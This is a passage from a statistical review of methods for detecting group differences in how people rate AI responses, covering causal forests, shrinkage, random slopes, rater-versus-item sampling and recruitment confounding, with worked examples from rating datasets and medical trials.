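Honest estimation is a poor choice for a list of 40 candidates, because an analyst can correct for the number of comparisons and keep all the data. Splitting the data makes more sense for a tree or forest, where the comparisons can't be counted.

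Results also depend on the random split, so two analysts who divide the same data with different seeds may report different groups, each with valid intervals. This problem is worse in small datasets. Half of the DICES panel is 52 people, so a tree with four leaves would average 13 people per leaf. Kuriabov and colleagues advise caution with leaves of fewer than 30 observations.

An honest tree can still split people into groups when the effect doesn't vary. When Kuriabov and colleagues simulated an effect that was the same for everyone, causal trees produced two or more groups in over half of the runs. The estimates in those groups would usually be similar, which a careful reader would notice, but someone who saw only the diagram would wrongly conclude that the effect differed between groups. Quoting the largest estimate from the leaves also brings back the winner's curse. If m leaves tie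 for the largest true effect, a one-sided 95% bound for the leaf with the largest estimate holds only 0.95ᵐ of the time, or 77% with five leaves.

Splitting the data also does not remove confounding. If a gap of 10 points exists only because of how a company recruited its raters, the gap will still average 10 points in both halves.

Splitting the data after choosing the group gives much weaker protection against false discoveries. León and Anderson describe a screen used in medical trials. The analyst finds a subgroup in the full data, divides its members in half at random many times, and keeps the subgroup if the estimated effect exceeds a threshold in both halves in, say, 90% of the divisions. They show that the pass rate depends almost entirely on the subgroup's original estimate and standard error, so passing is not independent replication. Passing at 90% is about the same as having an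 original estimate at least 1.64 standard errors above the threshold. If the threshold is zero, the best of 40 groups with no true differences would pass 87% of the time. Their own procedure keeps the screen but corrects the estimate separately.

### Shrinkage uses all the data

Partial pooling can correct the winner's curse without setting any data aside. Suppose the 40 true gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each estimate, made from all 400 raters, has a standard error of 0.10. The largest estimate will average 2.16 × √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.30. The pooling weight is one half, so the pooled estimate will average about 0.15, which is also the average true gap in the group with the largest estimate. The correction is right on average no matter how the analyst picked the group.

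This works because the assumed bell curve is correct. If instead one true gap is 0.30 and the other 39 are zero, the standard deviation of the true gaps is only 0.047. That gives a weight of 0.18, and pooling pulls an estimate of 0.30 down to about 0.06. An analyst would probably discard the one real finding. The horseshoe prior suits this pattern, but the study is meant partly to find out whether group differences are few and large or many and small.

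León and Anderson offer a correction that needs neither a prior nor a split. The analyst starts with a fixed list of candidate groups, gives every person a random weight, uses the same weights to recalculate the effect in every group, and picks the winner again. The amount by which the random weights raised the new winner's estimate measures the luck involved in winning. The analyst averages this amount over many repeats, then subtracts the average and a smaller adjustment for the group originally chosen from that group's original estimate. In simulations and two trials, this reduced the bias and improved the intervals.

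Two of the method's conditions matter for ratings. The analyst must rank the groups by the same statistic that the study will report, so a causal forest can propose groups, but its own scores should not be used to choose among them. The list of groups must also stay fixed. A tree that draws new boundaries each time the weights change violates this condition, and repeating the whole search answers a different question.

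### Tests that work after any search

*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) makes almost no assumptions about the algorithm used to predict effects, which can be a forest, a neural network or anything else. The analyst trains the algorithm on one part of the data and treats its predicted effects as a score, S, which may be badly wrong. The analyst then uses the rest of the data to test whether the score is related to the real effects.

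The main test is a regression called the best linear predictor:

Y = controls + β₁·(W − e) + β₂·(W − e)·(S − S̄) + error

As before, W marks a refusal and e is the chance of one. S̄ is the average score, and each rating has weight 1/(e(1 − e)). The coefficient β₁ is the average refusal effect, and β₂ is how much the actual effect rises when the predicted effect rises by one.

For example, a forest might predict an effect of −0.30 for heavy chatbot users and −0.05 for everyone else, a gap of 0.25. If the gap in the held-out data is 0.10, β₂ is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, so the forest overestimated the difference by a factor of 2.5. If refusals affect everyone equally, or if the predictions are noise, β₂ is zero. It helps that there is only one coefficient to test, whether the search covered 40 groups or 40,000.

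Chernozhukov and colleagues demonstrate the problem by simulating a treatment that has no effect. A random forest trained on 500 observations predicted effects that varied from person to person, but the regression on the other 500 did not reject β₂ = 0. Over 1,000 repeats, using the regression's predictions instead of the forest's reduced the error by 65% on average. A β₂ near zero does not prove that everyone responds alike, because the algorithm may have missed real differences.

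Analysts can also sort the held-out cases by predicted effect, perhaps into fifths, and estimate the actual average effect in each fifth. They can then compare the highest and lowest fifths by age, politics or any other feature. This comparison describes who is in each group, but it doesn't show which of several correlated features accounts for the difference in effects.

Imai and Li add two formal tests for these groups, one of whether the effects are all equal and one of whether they increase in the predicted order. Both depend on random assignment and random sampling, not on the quality of the algorithm. In their simulations, the intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time even with 100 held-out observations, but the estimates were very imprecise. With a causal forest, the true effect in the lowest fifth was 2.2, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5.

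Any single split is arbitrary, so Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure over many random splits. They report the median estimate and p-value, and medians or other quantiles of the confidence interval endpoints. This makes two researchers with the same data less likely to reach different conclusions. Imai and Li instead divide the data once into several parts, use each part in turn for testing and the rest for training, and include the uncertainty from the random division in the standard error. They report that their intervals are less conservative than Chernozhukov and colleagues', and that their estimates were in some cases more than 50% less variable than those from a single split.

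Searching for differences with either procedure has less statistical power than testing a correct guess made in advance. Chernozhukov and colleagues, who developed a method for searching, still say that researchers should specify in advance any difference they consider important. That is a strong argument for naming at least a few interactions.

These tests are also easy to get wrong. Athey and Wager suggested a simple check for causal forests, which they warned was somewhat heuristic: split people at the median predicted effect and compare the average doubly robust scores of the two halves. Coppock and Offer-Westort (2025), in *Note on testing for heterogeneity with grf*, tried it on simulated experiments in which five features predicted the outcome but the treatment effect was the same for everyone. They ran 500 simulations at each of four sample sizes, from 500 to 5,000. The check found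 differences far too often, and its false positive rate rose with the sample size.

One forest both ranked the people and supplied predictions for their scores, which caused part of the problem. Ranking people with a forest trained on the other half of the data was not enough, because that forest still contributed to the scores. The error rate returned to normal only when Coppock and Offer-Westort trained a separate forest on each half. They ranked people in half A with the forest from half B and calculated their scores with the forest from half A, then did the reverse for half B.

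### What happened in medical trials

In October 2026, Kuriabov and colleagues reanalyzed an HIV trial that compared a single drug with two-drug combinations in 2,139 patients. The outcome was the change in each patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after 20 weeks. The combinations raised the count by about 50 more than the single drug did. A joint test of interactions between treatment and 12 patient features was not significant (p = 0.44), and the smallest p-value for any one feature was 0.11.

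The tree methods found groups anyway. Virtual Twins estimates each patient's effect with random forests and fits an ordinary tree to the estimates. A causal distillation tree does the same with the predictions of a causal forest. Another method fits a tree to outcomes transformed so that their average equals the treatment effect. Kuriabov and colleagues ran each of them on 50 random splits of the data:

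| Method | Groups reported | Feature used for the first cut | Direct test of that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Twins | At least 4 every time | CD4 count at the start, in 34 of 50 splits | p = 0.67 |
| Tree on transformed outcomes | At least 4 every time | Months of earlier treatment, in all 50 | p = 0.27 |
| Causal distillation tree | At least 5 every time, about 11 on average | Moved between CD4 count, weight and months of earlier treatment | Varies |
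| Kuriabov and colleagues' method | 1 every time | None | None |

The tree on transformed outcomes made the same first cut 50 times out of 50, and an analyst who used only that method might reasonably have called the cut robust. But each tree used 80% of the patients, so any two trees shared about 80% of their patients, and a chance pattern in the trial would appear in nearly all of them. Kuriabov and colleagues call this a stable false discovery. Agreement across splits shows only that a result does not depend on the split, so new patients are needed to show that it is more than a coincidence.

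The comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods, and a method that rarely splits can easily miss real subgroups. They therefore added artificial subgroups to the trial's data to see what their method could detect. When there was no subgroup, it split in only 2% of runs. It began to find a subgroup when the gap in effects was twice the trial's average effect, and it succeeded in about half of the runs when the gap was three times the average. The trial could easily contain a difference of 30 or 40 cells that this method would miss.

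A second trial, with 563 colon cancer patients, shows how honest estimates can be misread. In some runs, the method used by Kuriabov and colleagues split the patients by sex. In one of these runs, treatment lowered the risk of recurrence by 35 percentage points among men (95% interval 9 to 61) and by 13 among women, with an interval from a 39-point reduction to a 12-point increase. Kuriabov and colleagues describe a significant benefit for men and an interval that includes zero for women. But the heterogeneous effect is the difference between the two estimates, 22 points, and combining their standard errors gives an interval of about −14 to 58 points, which includes zero. The direct test of the interaction in the whole trial gave p = 0.052, without correcting for the eight other features tested.

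Chen and colleagues' study of aspirin after strokes shows the sharpest contrast between results on training data and on new data. They trained 17 methods on two-thirds of the patients in a trial and tested them on the remaining third. One measure, the c-for-benefit, is how often the patient in a pair with the larger predicted benefit actually benefits more, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score on training data | Score on new patients |
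|---|---|---|
| T-learner with random forests | 0.972 | 0.491 |
| Tree with a regression in each leaf | 0.794 | 0.502 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 |
| T-learner with logistic regressions | 0.541 | 0.502 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 |

On new patients, all 17 methods scored between 0.491 and 0.524. The Bayesian causal forest, which strongly shrinks differences between effects and had found little variation to begin with, was the only one whose score did not change. Another measure compares the predictions with the assumption that aspirin affects everyone equally. Of the 16 methods with a result, 14 did worse than that assumption. The exceptions were the causal forest, which barely beat it, and an X-learner made from Bayesian trees. Every method also failed when trained on one of the two trials and tested on the other.

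Chen and colleagues also simulated 20,000 patients whose effects followed a logistic formula with interactions. The logistic methods estimated these effects accurately, but the causal forest did poorly. The simulation favors methods that use the right formula, but an analyst whose theory is correct would have the same advantage.

### The largest search on ratings

In May 2026, Maurer and colleagues published a search of this kind, using people's ratings of offensiveness, toxicity or hate speech in social media comments and other online posts, not AI outputs. The search covered up to 19 rater characteristics and started with more than 300 text features, such as the number of slurs or long words. The researchers dropped text features that largely duplicated others and entered the rest, along with interactions, into multilevel models with a horseshoe prior. The main text gives a maximum of 5,264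 fixed effects, but the appendix lists far fewer for each model. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Ratings | Raters | Effects per model | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 13,036 | 262 | 455 | 7 effects: 5 text features and 2 interactions between rater and text |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 17,693 | 1,385 | 677 | 15 effects: 11 text features, 3 interactions between rater and text, 1 between two rater features |
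| D3CODE (toxicity) | 139,379 | 4,309 | 816 | About half of the survivors appeared in both halves of the raters |
| CTDP (toxic content) | 221,087, about 16% of them used | 10,958 | 1,652 | No interaction between rater and text in more than one of three subsets |

Only 7 of the 455 effects in POPQUORN survived shrinkage, whereas about 45 would pass a 90% test by chance without it. One of the 7 has the form of a heterogeneous effect, with hateful words raising older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, the surviving interactions were between ideology and words of surprise, between education and expressions of uncertainty, and between religion and nonstandard words, though the last was an artifact of which raters saw which comments. Only one effect, the number of negative words, survived in both datasets. No rater trait survived on its own in either.

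Maurer and colleagues tested replication most directly in D3CODE. They randomly split its raters into halves with similar characteristics and fitted the same model to each. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both, but others did not. For instance, an interaction between living in Egypt and abusive words survived only in the first half.

That is much better than chance. If 20 of the 816 effects had survived at random in each half, we would expect fewer than one to survive in both. The effects that failed to recur may still be real. If every survivor were real but each half of the raters had only a 50% chance of detecting it, about half would fail to recur. The survivors could also be a mixture of strong effects that always replicate and false ones that never do. We can't tell these cases apart from this study, because nobody knows which effects are real.

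Both halves also rated the same comments. If the few comments with many abusive words were unusual in some other way, both groups of raters would react to that, and a false effect would replicate. The three CTDP subsets are a stricter test because each has new raters and new comments. Two rater measures survived in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. These are opinions about the same comment, so they nearly restate the rating. All six interactions that survived in at least two subsets were between measures of the rater, including these opinions, and none involved a property of the text. But each subset had only about 12,000 ratings for 1,652 effects, so the analysis could have missed many real interactions.

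The results did not depend much on the details of the prior. On POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues tried three versions of the horseshoe prior and two ways of modeling the rating scale, and the estimates from any two versions had a correlation above 0.91. But all three versions of the prior assume that most effects are negligible. The models also leave out random slopes, so a few unusual people could account for some of the surviving interactions between rater and text.

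### Which failures each approach prevents

| Failure | A few interactions named in advance | Shrinkage | Honest estimation | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's effect is too large | Little selection to correct | Corrected if the prior fits | Corrected, unless someone quotes only the largest leaf | Shows how far the predictions exaggerate |
| Groups appear where none exist | Rare with a short list | Less common | Still common | Limited to the chosen error rate |
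| The analyst credits the wrong feature | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A real difference goes unnoticed | Certain if it is not on the list | Possible if the prior is too strict | More likely, with half the data | More likely, with part of the data |
| Confounding creates the difference | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The approaches work well together. A study can name a few interactions, test them on all the raters, and then search for others with a forest. The groups the forest finds are worth testing on new raters if β₂ is clearly positive in held-out data, but not worth reporting if β₂ is indistinguishable from zero.

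The medical trials cannot show which approach is best for ratings, where each person can judge many items and the content varies as much as the people do. A direct comparison would start with a dataset in which researchers randomly choose whether each rater sees a refusal or an answer. They would hold out some raters and some prompts and give the rest of the data to three teams. One team would name up to ten interactions before opening the data, another would put every listed interaction into a model with a horseshoe prior, and the third would use an honest causal forest. Each team would submit its groups and the gap it expects in each, and the researchers would check these predictions against the held-out data.

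The researchers could also shuffle the refusal labels, so that every true gap is zero, and count how many groups each team still reports. Then they could change some verdicts to create known gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points and record how often each team finds them. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 10-point gap between two equal groups, they would need to set aside about 3,100 raters who judge one response each, or about 12,500 for a 5-point gap.

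If the groups found by the forest kept most of their predicted gaps among new raters, and included some that nobody had named in advance, searching would be worth the loss of power. If the ten named interactions predicted the new gaps just as well, most studies would do better to use their raters to test those interactions.

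## Repeated ratings and the number of independent people

The sample sizes at the end of the last section apply when each rater judges only one response. In most studies, each person makes dozens or hundreds of judgments, so even a very large dataset may include only a few people.

### What 30,000 ratings are worth

Suppose that two groups of 50 raters judge the same 300 items on a numerical scale. Within each group, raters' baselines have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the rest of each rating has a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who treats all 30,000 ratings as independent would calculate the standard error of the gap in strictness as

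√((0.8² + 1²) × (1/15,000 + 1/15,000)) ≈ 0.015

But each group contains only 50 baselines. A rater's average over 300 items has a variance of 0.8² + 1²/300 between raters, so the correct standard error is

√(2 × (0.8² + 1/300) / 50) ≈ 0.16

This is almost eleven times as large. If the two groups were equally strict on average in the wider population, the first calculation would still produce a significant gap 86% of the time.

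Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between people. Here ρ is 0.64/1.64 = 0.39 and the design effect is about 118. For measuring strictness, the 30,000 ratings are about as informative as one rating each from 255 different people.

Having each rater judge more items barely reduces the standard error, which would be 0.17 with 10 items per rater and 0.16 with 3,000. Doubling the number of raters would reduce it to 0.11.

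### Why a random intercept is not enough

Interactions involve a different comparison. Suppose that half of the 300 items have some content feature. Each rater's own feature effect is their average rating of the 150 items with the feature minus their average rating of the other 150. If these effects have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' feature effects is

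√(2 × (0.4² + 1/150 + 1/150) / 50) ≈ 0.08

It is smaller than 0.16 because a strict rater is strict about both sets of items, so the baseline cancels in the subtraction.

For the same reason, a random intercept does not correct the standard error of the interaction. It accounts for raters' baselines, which have already canceled, but not for variation in how raters respond to the feature. In this example, a model with random intercepts and no random slopes would give a standard error of about 0.024, compared with 0.030 if every rating were treated as independent. Adding the intercepts therefore narrows an interval that was already much too narrow. With no true difference between the groups, the random-intercept model would produce a significant interaction 58% of the time.

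Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated datasets of 24 people in two groups with no true interaction. Each person gave 4, 8 or 16 responses in each of two conditions. Models with random intercepts alone found a significant interaction in 17%, 27% and 40% of datasets, respectively. More responses per person produced more false positives because they shrank the reported standard error without adding any people. Models with a random slope found a significant interaction in about 6% of datasets. After Barr adjusted for false positives, adding the slope reduced power only slightly, from 65% to 62% with 16 responses.

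To test a three-way interaction, such as whether race changes the combined effect of severity and racial content, a model needs a random slope for that combination. In Barr's simulations, models that lacked only this slope produced false positives 24% of the time with 16 responses, compared with 20% for models with no slopes.

Leaving out the slope means assuming that the recorded trait explains every difference in how people respond to the feature. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope*, studied the equivalent problem in surveys, where respondents are grouped by country as ratings are grouped by rater. In their simulations, omitting the slope could make confidence intervals substantially too narrow even when the country's characteristic explained 95% of the variation in slopes. Across 30 interactions in real data from 28 countries, adding the slope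 reduced the t-statistic by 42% on average.

An analyst can avoid much of this without multilevel software. When all raters judge the same items, the analyst can subtract one of each person's two averages from the other, which gives 100 differences, one per person. An ordinary t-test can then compare the 50 differences in one group with the 50 in the other. The equivalent test in Barr's simulations had an error rate of about 5%.

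Maurer and colleagues left random slopes out of their search partly because they saw no strong theoretical basis for them, although they also conclude that individuals differ in how they respond to certain items. The effect on their results could be modest. Suppose each rater judges 50 comments, the residual standard deviation is 1, and raters' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1 per standard deviation of the text feature. The correct standard errors for the interactions would be about 22% larger than the reported ones. If an interaction's reported interval only just excluded zero, the corrected interval would include it.

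### Keeping each rater's data together in a forest

Honest estimation fails if the analyst splits ratings instead of raters. Suppose one of the 100 raters is a 61-year-old nurse whose feature effect is 0.8 above average. A random split of the ratings puts about 150 of the nurse's ratings in each half. A tree can isolate the nurse by age and occupation in the first half. The second half will then seem to confirm the finding, with an estimate almost five standard errors above the average, because it contains ratings from the same person.

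The procedure in Athey and Wager, which they applied to students in schools, would work on ratings as follows:

1. Draw a random set of raters for each tree.
2. Draw the same number of ratings from each of them, or all of a rater's ratings if there are too few.
3. Put each rater entirely in the half that chooses the splits or entirely in the half that estimates the effects.
4. Predict a rating only from trees that used none of that rater's data.
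5. Average the doubly robust scores within each rater, then calculate the standard error from the variation between raters' averages.

Li, Harhay and colleagues describe the same sampling by cluster in grf, the standard software for causal forests. *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (2025) resamples clusters and also models the correlation within them.

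Athey and Wager also ran the analysis without these precautions. When they ignored schools, the variance of the predicted effects was almost six times as large, and a test found strong evidence of differences between students. But when they trained the same kind of forest on four-fifths of the schools and tested its predictions on the rest, they found no evidence of these differences (t-statistic of 0.06).

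One comparison chosen in advance gave stronger evidence that the effects varied. The workshop that supplied the data had named two school characteristics of particular interest, one of which was students' existing beliefs about intelligence. Athey and Wager averaged the scores within each of the 76 schools and compared schools above and below the median on that characteristic. The effects differed clearly between the two groups (p = 0.003), although the evidence was weaker in a regression that included the other school characteristics (p = 0.10).

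### When every rater judges the same items

Splitting the data by rater leaves the same items in both parts, as in the two halves of D3CODE. If three of the refusals in a study happen to mock religion, both parts will include them, and even estimates from an honest tree may suggest that religious people dislike refusals in general.

Psychologists have long faced this problem. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that researchers who test people on a few syllogisms usually want conclusions about all syllogisms, so they need to treat the syllogisms as a sample, just as they do the people. A multilevel model does this with the item slope w_j·g_i.

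If the gap between the groups in the running example varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.3, this variation contributes a standard error of 0.035 to the interaction estimate. Because the squares of the standard errors add, the total rises only from 0.083 to 0.090. With 20 items instead of 300, the items alone would contribute 0.13, and recruiting more raters could not reduce that.

A forest can deal with shared items if the analyst splits both the raters and the items into halves, which makes four blocks. The search uses one block, and the estimation uses the block with the other raters and the other items. The remaining two blocks, which contain half of the ratings, go unused.

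Another idea is to subtract item baselines as well as rater baselines. *Attenuated Heterogeneity in Fixed-Effects Causal Forests, and a Cross-Fitted Correction* (2026) studies trees for units observed repeatedly over time. At every node, these trees subtract each unit's average and each time period's average from both the outcome and the treatment. For ratings, the raters would be the units and the items would be the time periods. But if everyone judges the same response, the content feature never varies within an item, so subtracting the item's average removes it completely. The method could work only if the item were a prompt and some raters saw a refusal while others saw an answer.

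### The POPQUORN reanalysis

The offensiveness study that Maurer and colleagues refitted shows how much the choice of random effects can matter. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 people in the United States to rate 50 Reddit comments each for offensiveness, from 1 to 5. The ratings are part of the POPQUORN dataset. Pei and Jurgens fitted a regression with a random intercept for each comment but none for each rater. They found significant differences by race, age and gender identity, and concluded that background plays a significant role in people's judgments.

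In an appendix, Maurer and colleagues refitted this regression with the same predictors, first with the comment intercepts alone and then with rater intercepts as well. Standard errors are in parentheses:

| Comparison | Comment intercepts only | Rater intercepts added | New p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian raters | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) | 0.16 |
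| White and Asian raters | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) | 0.46 |
| Nonbinary raters and men | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) | 0.29 |
| Raters aged 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.16) | 0.06 |

The estimates hardly changed, but the standard errors became about 3.6 times as large, and no demographic effect remained significant. The predictors were the same, so the rater intercepts account for the whole loss of significance here. With 50 ratings per person, the design effect formula gives this factor if 24% of the variance left after accounting for the comments comes from differences between raters, a plausible share for offensiveness.

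The reanalysis does not rule out a large difference between the groups. The 95% interval for the gap between Black and Asian raters runs from −0.13 to 0.50, and half a point is large on a five-point scale. If the true gap were 0.19, a study would need about 1,400 raters, with a similar mix of groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the existing raters judge an unlimited number of comments would reduce the standard error by only about 3%.

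No rater trait survived on its own in Maurer and colleagues' larger search. Rater intercepts may not be the only reason, because that search also added text features, interactions and a horseshoe prior. All of these estimates concern how strict raters are. The corresponding correction for heterogeneous effects would be a random slope.

### Separating stable disagreement from inconsistency

A model with rater intercepts and slopes still cannot separate opinion from noise in the remaining variation unless the same person judges the same item twice. The same is true for yes-or-no verdicts.

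If the noise in each numerical rating has variance σ_e², the difference between two ratings of the same item by the same person has variance 2σ_e². If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.85, then σ_e² = 0.85²/2 ≈ 0.36. The other 0.64 of the residual variance of 1 in the running example would come from stable opinions about particular items.

Inconsistency can also create a false heterogeneous effect. Suppose a feature raises "unsafe" verdicts by 40 points in both groups, but raters in group A accidentally reverse 5% of their verdicts and those in group B reverse 20%. Random reversals at a rate f multiply a feature effect by 1 − 2f, so the observed effects would be 36 points in group A and 24 in group B. Group B would seem to care less about the feature.

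Few preference datasets contain repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for them in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these cases the rater had no real preference to report, as when one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot, as when someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, these figures do not show how often raters contradict themselves.

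The broader comparisons use similar prompts instead of identical ones. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs, as the first section described, but only 20% of all 683 pairs were inconsistent. Raters with many similar pairs must therefore have been more consistent than the typical rater. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power by similar means. Some of these gaps may come from real differences in how the requests sound, so they give only a rough upper limit on noise.

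Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. This makes the false group differences described above less likely there, although small ones remain possible.

An analyst who removes inconsistent raters might be selecting strict ones. Raters with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the others, and filtering out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. Part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give repeated ratings that are 15 points apart.

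Asking each rater to judge 15 of 300 items a second time, well after the first, would add only 5% to the number of ratings and would measure the noise separately in each group. Repeated ratings would not reveal consistent differences in how people interpret the question, such as one rater taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

### Whether to pay for more raters or more items

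Several studies examine how to divide a fixed budget between items and ratings per item, and their findings seem to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of AI systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings for half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible.

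*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difference to what the study measures. In its simulations, 1,000 total ratings were enough to tell two models apart on at least one measure in every dataset, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarizes the advice, which is to use more items to check whether a model matches the majority's verdict and more raters per item to check whether it matches the full range of opinion.

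Those simulations drew each rating independently, as if nobody judged more than one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations by resampling real ratings. They compared a model that answers as people do with a copy that had 30% of its responses randomly altered. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each item and 0.045 when the same raters judged every item. In a toxicity dataset where people had rated comments in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings required from 500 to 2,500.

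When Pandita, Welty and colleagues altered only 20% of the responses and used the same raters for every item, accuracy never reached significance on DICES, even with 50,000 ratings. Half as many ratings had seemed sufficient when they drew new raters for each item.

All five studies compare models, and Pandita, Welty and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work. A heterogeneous effect is a difference between people in their response to a difference between items, so its precision depends on the numbers of both. With n raters per group, m items per rater and M items in the whole study, half of them with the feature, the squared standard error in the running example is approximately

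(2/n) × (0.4² + 4/m) + 4 × 0.3²/M

The 0.4 is the variation in raters' slopes, and the 0.3 is the variation in items' gaps between the groups. The table shows several ways to spend 30,000 ratings, along with the smallest difference in feature effects that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Raters | Items per rater | Items in total | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
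| 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 300 | 300 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 150 | 150 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The last design is by far the best because it has many raters and many items, with each person judging a different small selection. It requires assigning items to raters at random and using a model that accounts for items' baselines. D3CODE comes close, with 4,309 raters who each judged about 32 comments. The DICES panel is closer to the second row, though with fewer people in each racial group.

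Spreading the ratings across more people makes it harder to learn about any one person. With 300 items per rater, about 92% of the variation in raters' estimated feature effects would reflect real differences between them. With 30 items, that falls to 55%, and with 10 it falls to 29%. A developer who wants to model individuals therefore needs longer sessions than one who wants to compare groups.

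## Confounding from recruitment, item assignment and correlated content

The most efficient design in the last section works only if researchers assign items to raters at random. Many datasets lack random assignment, and estimates from them can be wrong. Two groups of raters may seem to respond differently because they were recruited from different sources or judged different items. Researchers may also attribute a real difference to the wrong content feature when two features tend to occur together. Collecting more ratings makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct these errors.

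### Groups recruited through different channels

Suppose a refusal lowers the share of satisfied raters by 30 points among heavy chatbot users and by 5 points among everyone else, regardless of age. Half of younger people and half of older people are heavy users, so the average effect in the population is 17.5 points in both age groups. A company recruits older raters through a general survey panel, where half are heavy users, and younger raters through an advertisement inside a chatbot, where 90% are heavy users. The average effect among its younger raters is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 points, so the company measures a 10-point gap between age groups that does not exist in the population.

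Partial pooling doesn't reliably remove this gap, because it corrects for chance and the gap has another cause. If true gaps between groups typically vary by 10 points and the estimate has a standard error of 10, the pooling weight is one half and the gap shrinks to 5. With enough raters to bring the standard error down to 2, the weight is 100 / (100 + 4) = 0.96, and almost all of the false gap remains. Honest estimation doesn't remove it either, because people who answered the advertisement end up in both halves of the data (see the section on false discoveries).

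An analyst with a record of each person's chatbot use could solve the problem by adding both chatbot use and its interaction with refusal to the regression. Adding chatbot use alone would leave the 10 points in place, because that term only lets heavy users be stricter or more lenient overall. A causal forest could find the interaction without the analyst specifying it, as long as chatbot use had been recorded.

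### The phase effect

The largest group difference in Homan and colleagues shows how hard this is to untangle in real data. They combined three rounds of data collection, which they call phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | The same 990 | 350 new ones, more of them unsafe |
| Raters | 96 | 96, including 13 from phase 1 | 104 |
| Location | India and the US, unevenly mixed | India and the US, in equal numbers for each conversation | US only |
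| Traits balanced in recruitment | Gender and location | Gender and location | Gender, race and age |

Among South Asian raters, the estimated chance of calling a conversation safe fell from 63% in phase 1 to 11% in phase 3. White raters changed much less. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 7% to 13%. On the probit model's scale of concern, these shifts are about 1.56 and 0.35. A shift of 1.56 would have raised the White raters' chance from 7% to 53%.

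These shifts led Homan and colleagues to suggest that raters of color are more sensitive to unsafe content. That idea assumes, as they noted, that phase is a proxy for severity. But the phases also differed in where the raters lived and how the team recruited them. A South Asian rater in phase 1 could live in India or the United States, while everyone in phase 3 lived in the United States.

Suppose that South Asian raters in the United States were stricter about every conversation than those in India, and that both groups responded to the harsher content exactly as White raters did. If all the South Asian raters in phase 1 had lived in India, a difference in strictness of 1.2 would reproduce the whole result. If only three-quarters had, the difference would need to be 1.6. Both differences are large compared with the standard deviation between individual raters, which is about 0.85. Location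 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it could easily explain a substantial part.

The phase 3 estimate also depends on few people. Only 34 raters in that phase were not White, Black or Latine, and only some of those were South Asian. Raters also answered 16 safety questions in phase 3, compared with up to 24 in the other phases. Since a single "unsafe" answer made the overall verdict unsafe, fewer questions should have produced fewer unsafe verdicts, so this change probably makes the shift look smaller than it was.

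When Homan and colleagues replaced phase with the experts' severity grades, the probability that South Asian raters responded more strongly than White raters fell from 100% to 91%, and the probability that the difference was big enough to matter fell from 100% to 72%. This suggests that severity accounts for only part of the phase effect. But the severity models do not settle the question. They combine the phases without including phase as a predictor (it was too closely correlated with severity), so differences in location and recruitment can still influence their estimates.

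Homan and colleagues also say that imbalanced data cannot explain the differences between phases, because multilevel models account for imbalance. These models allow for groups of different sizes, but they cannot make up for ratings that nobody collected, and no rater in India judged a phase 3 conversation.

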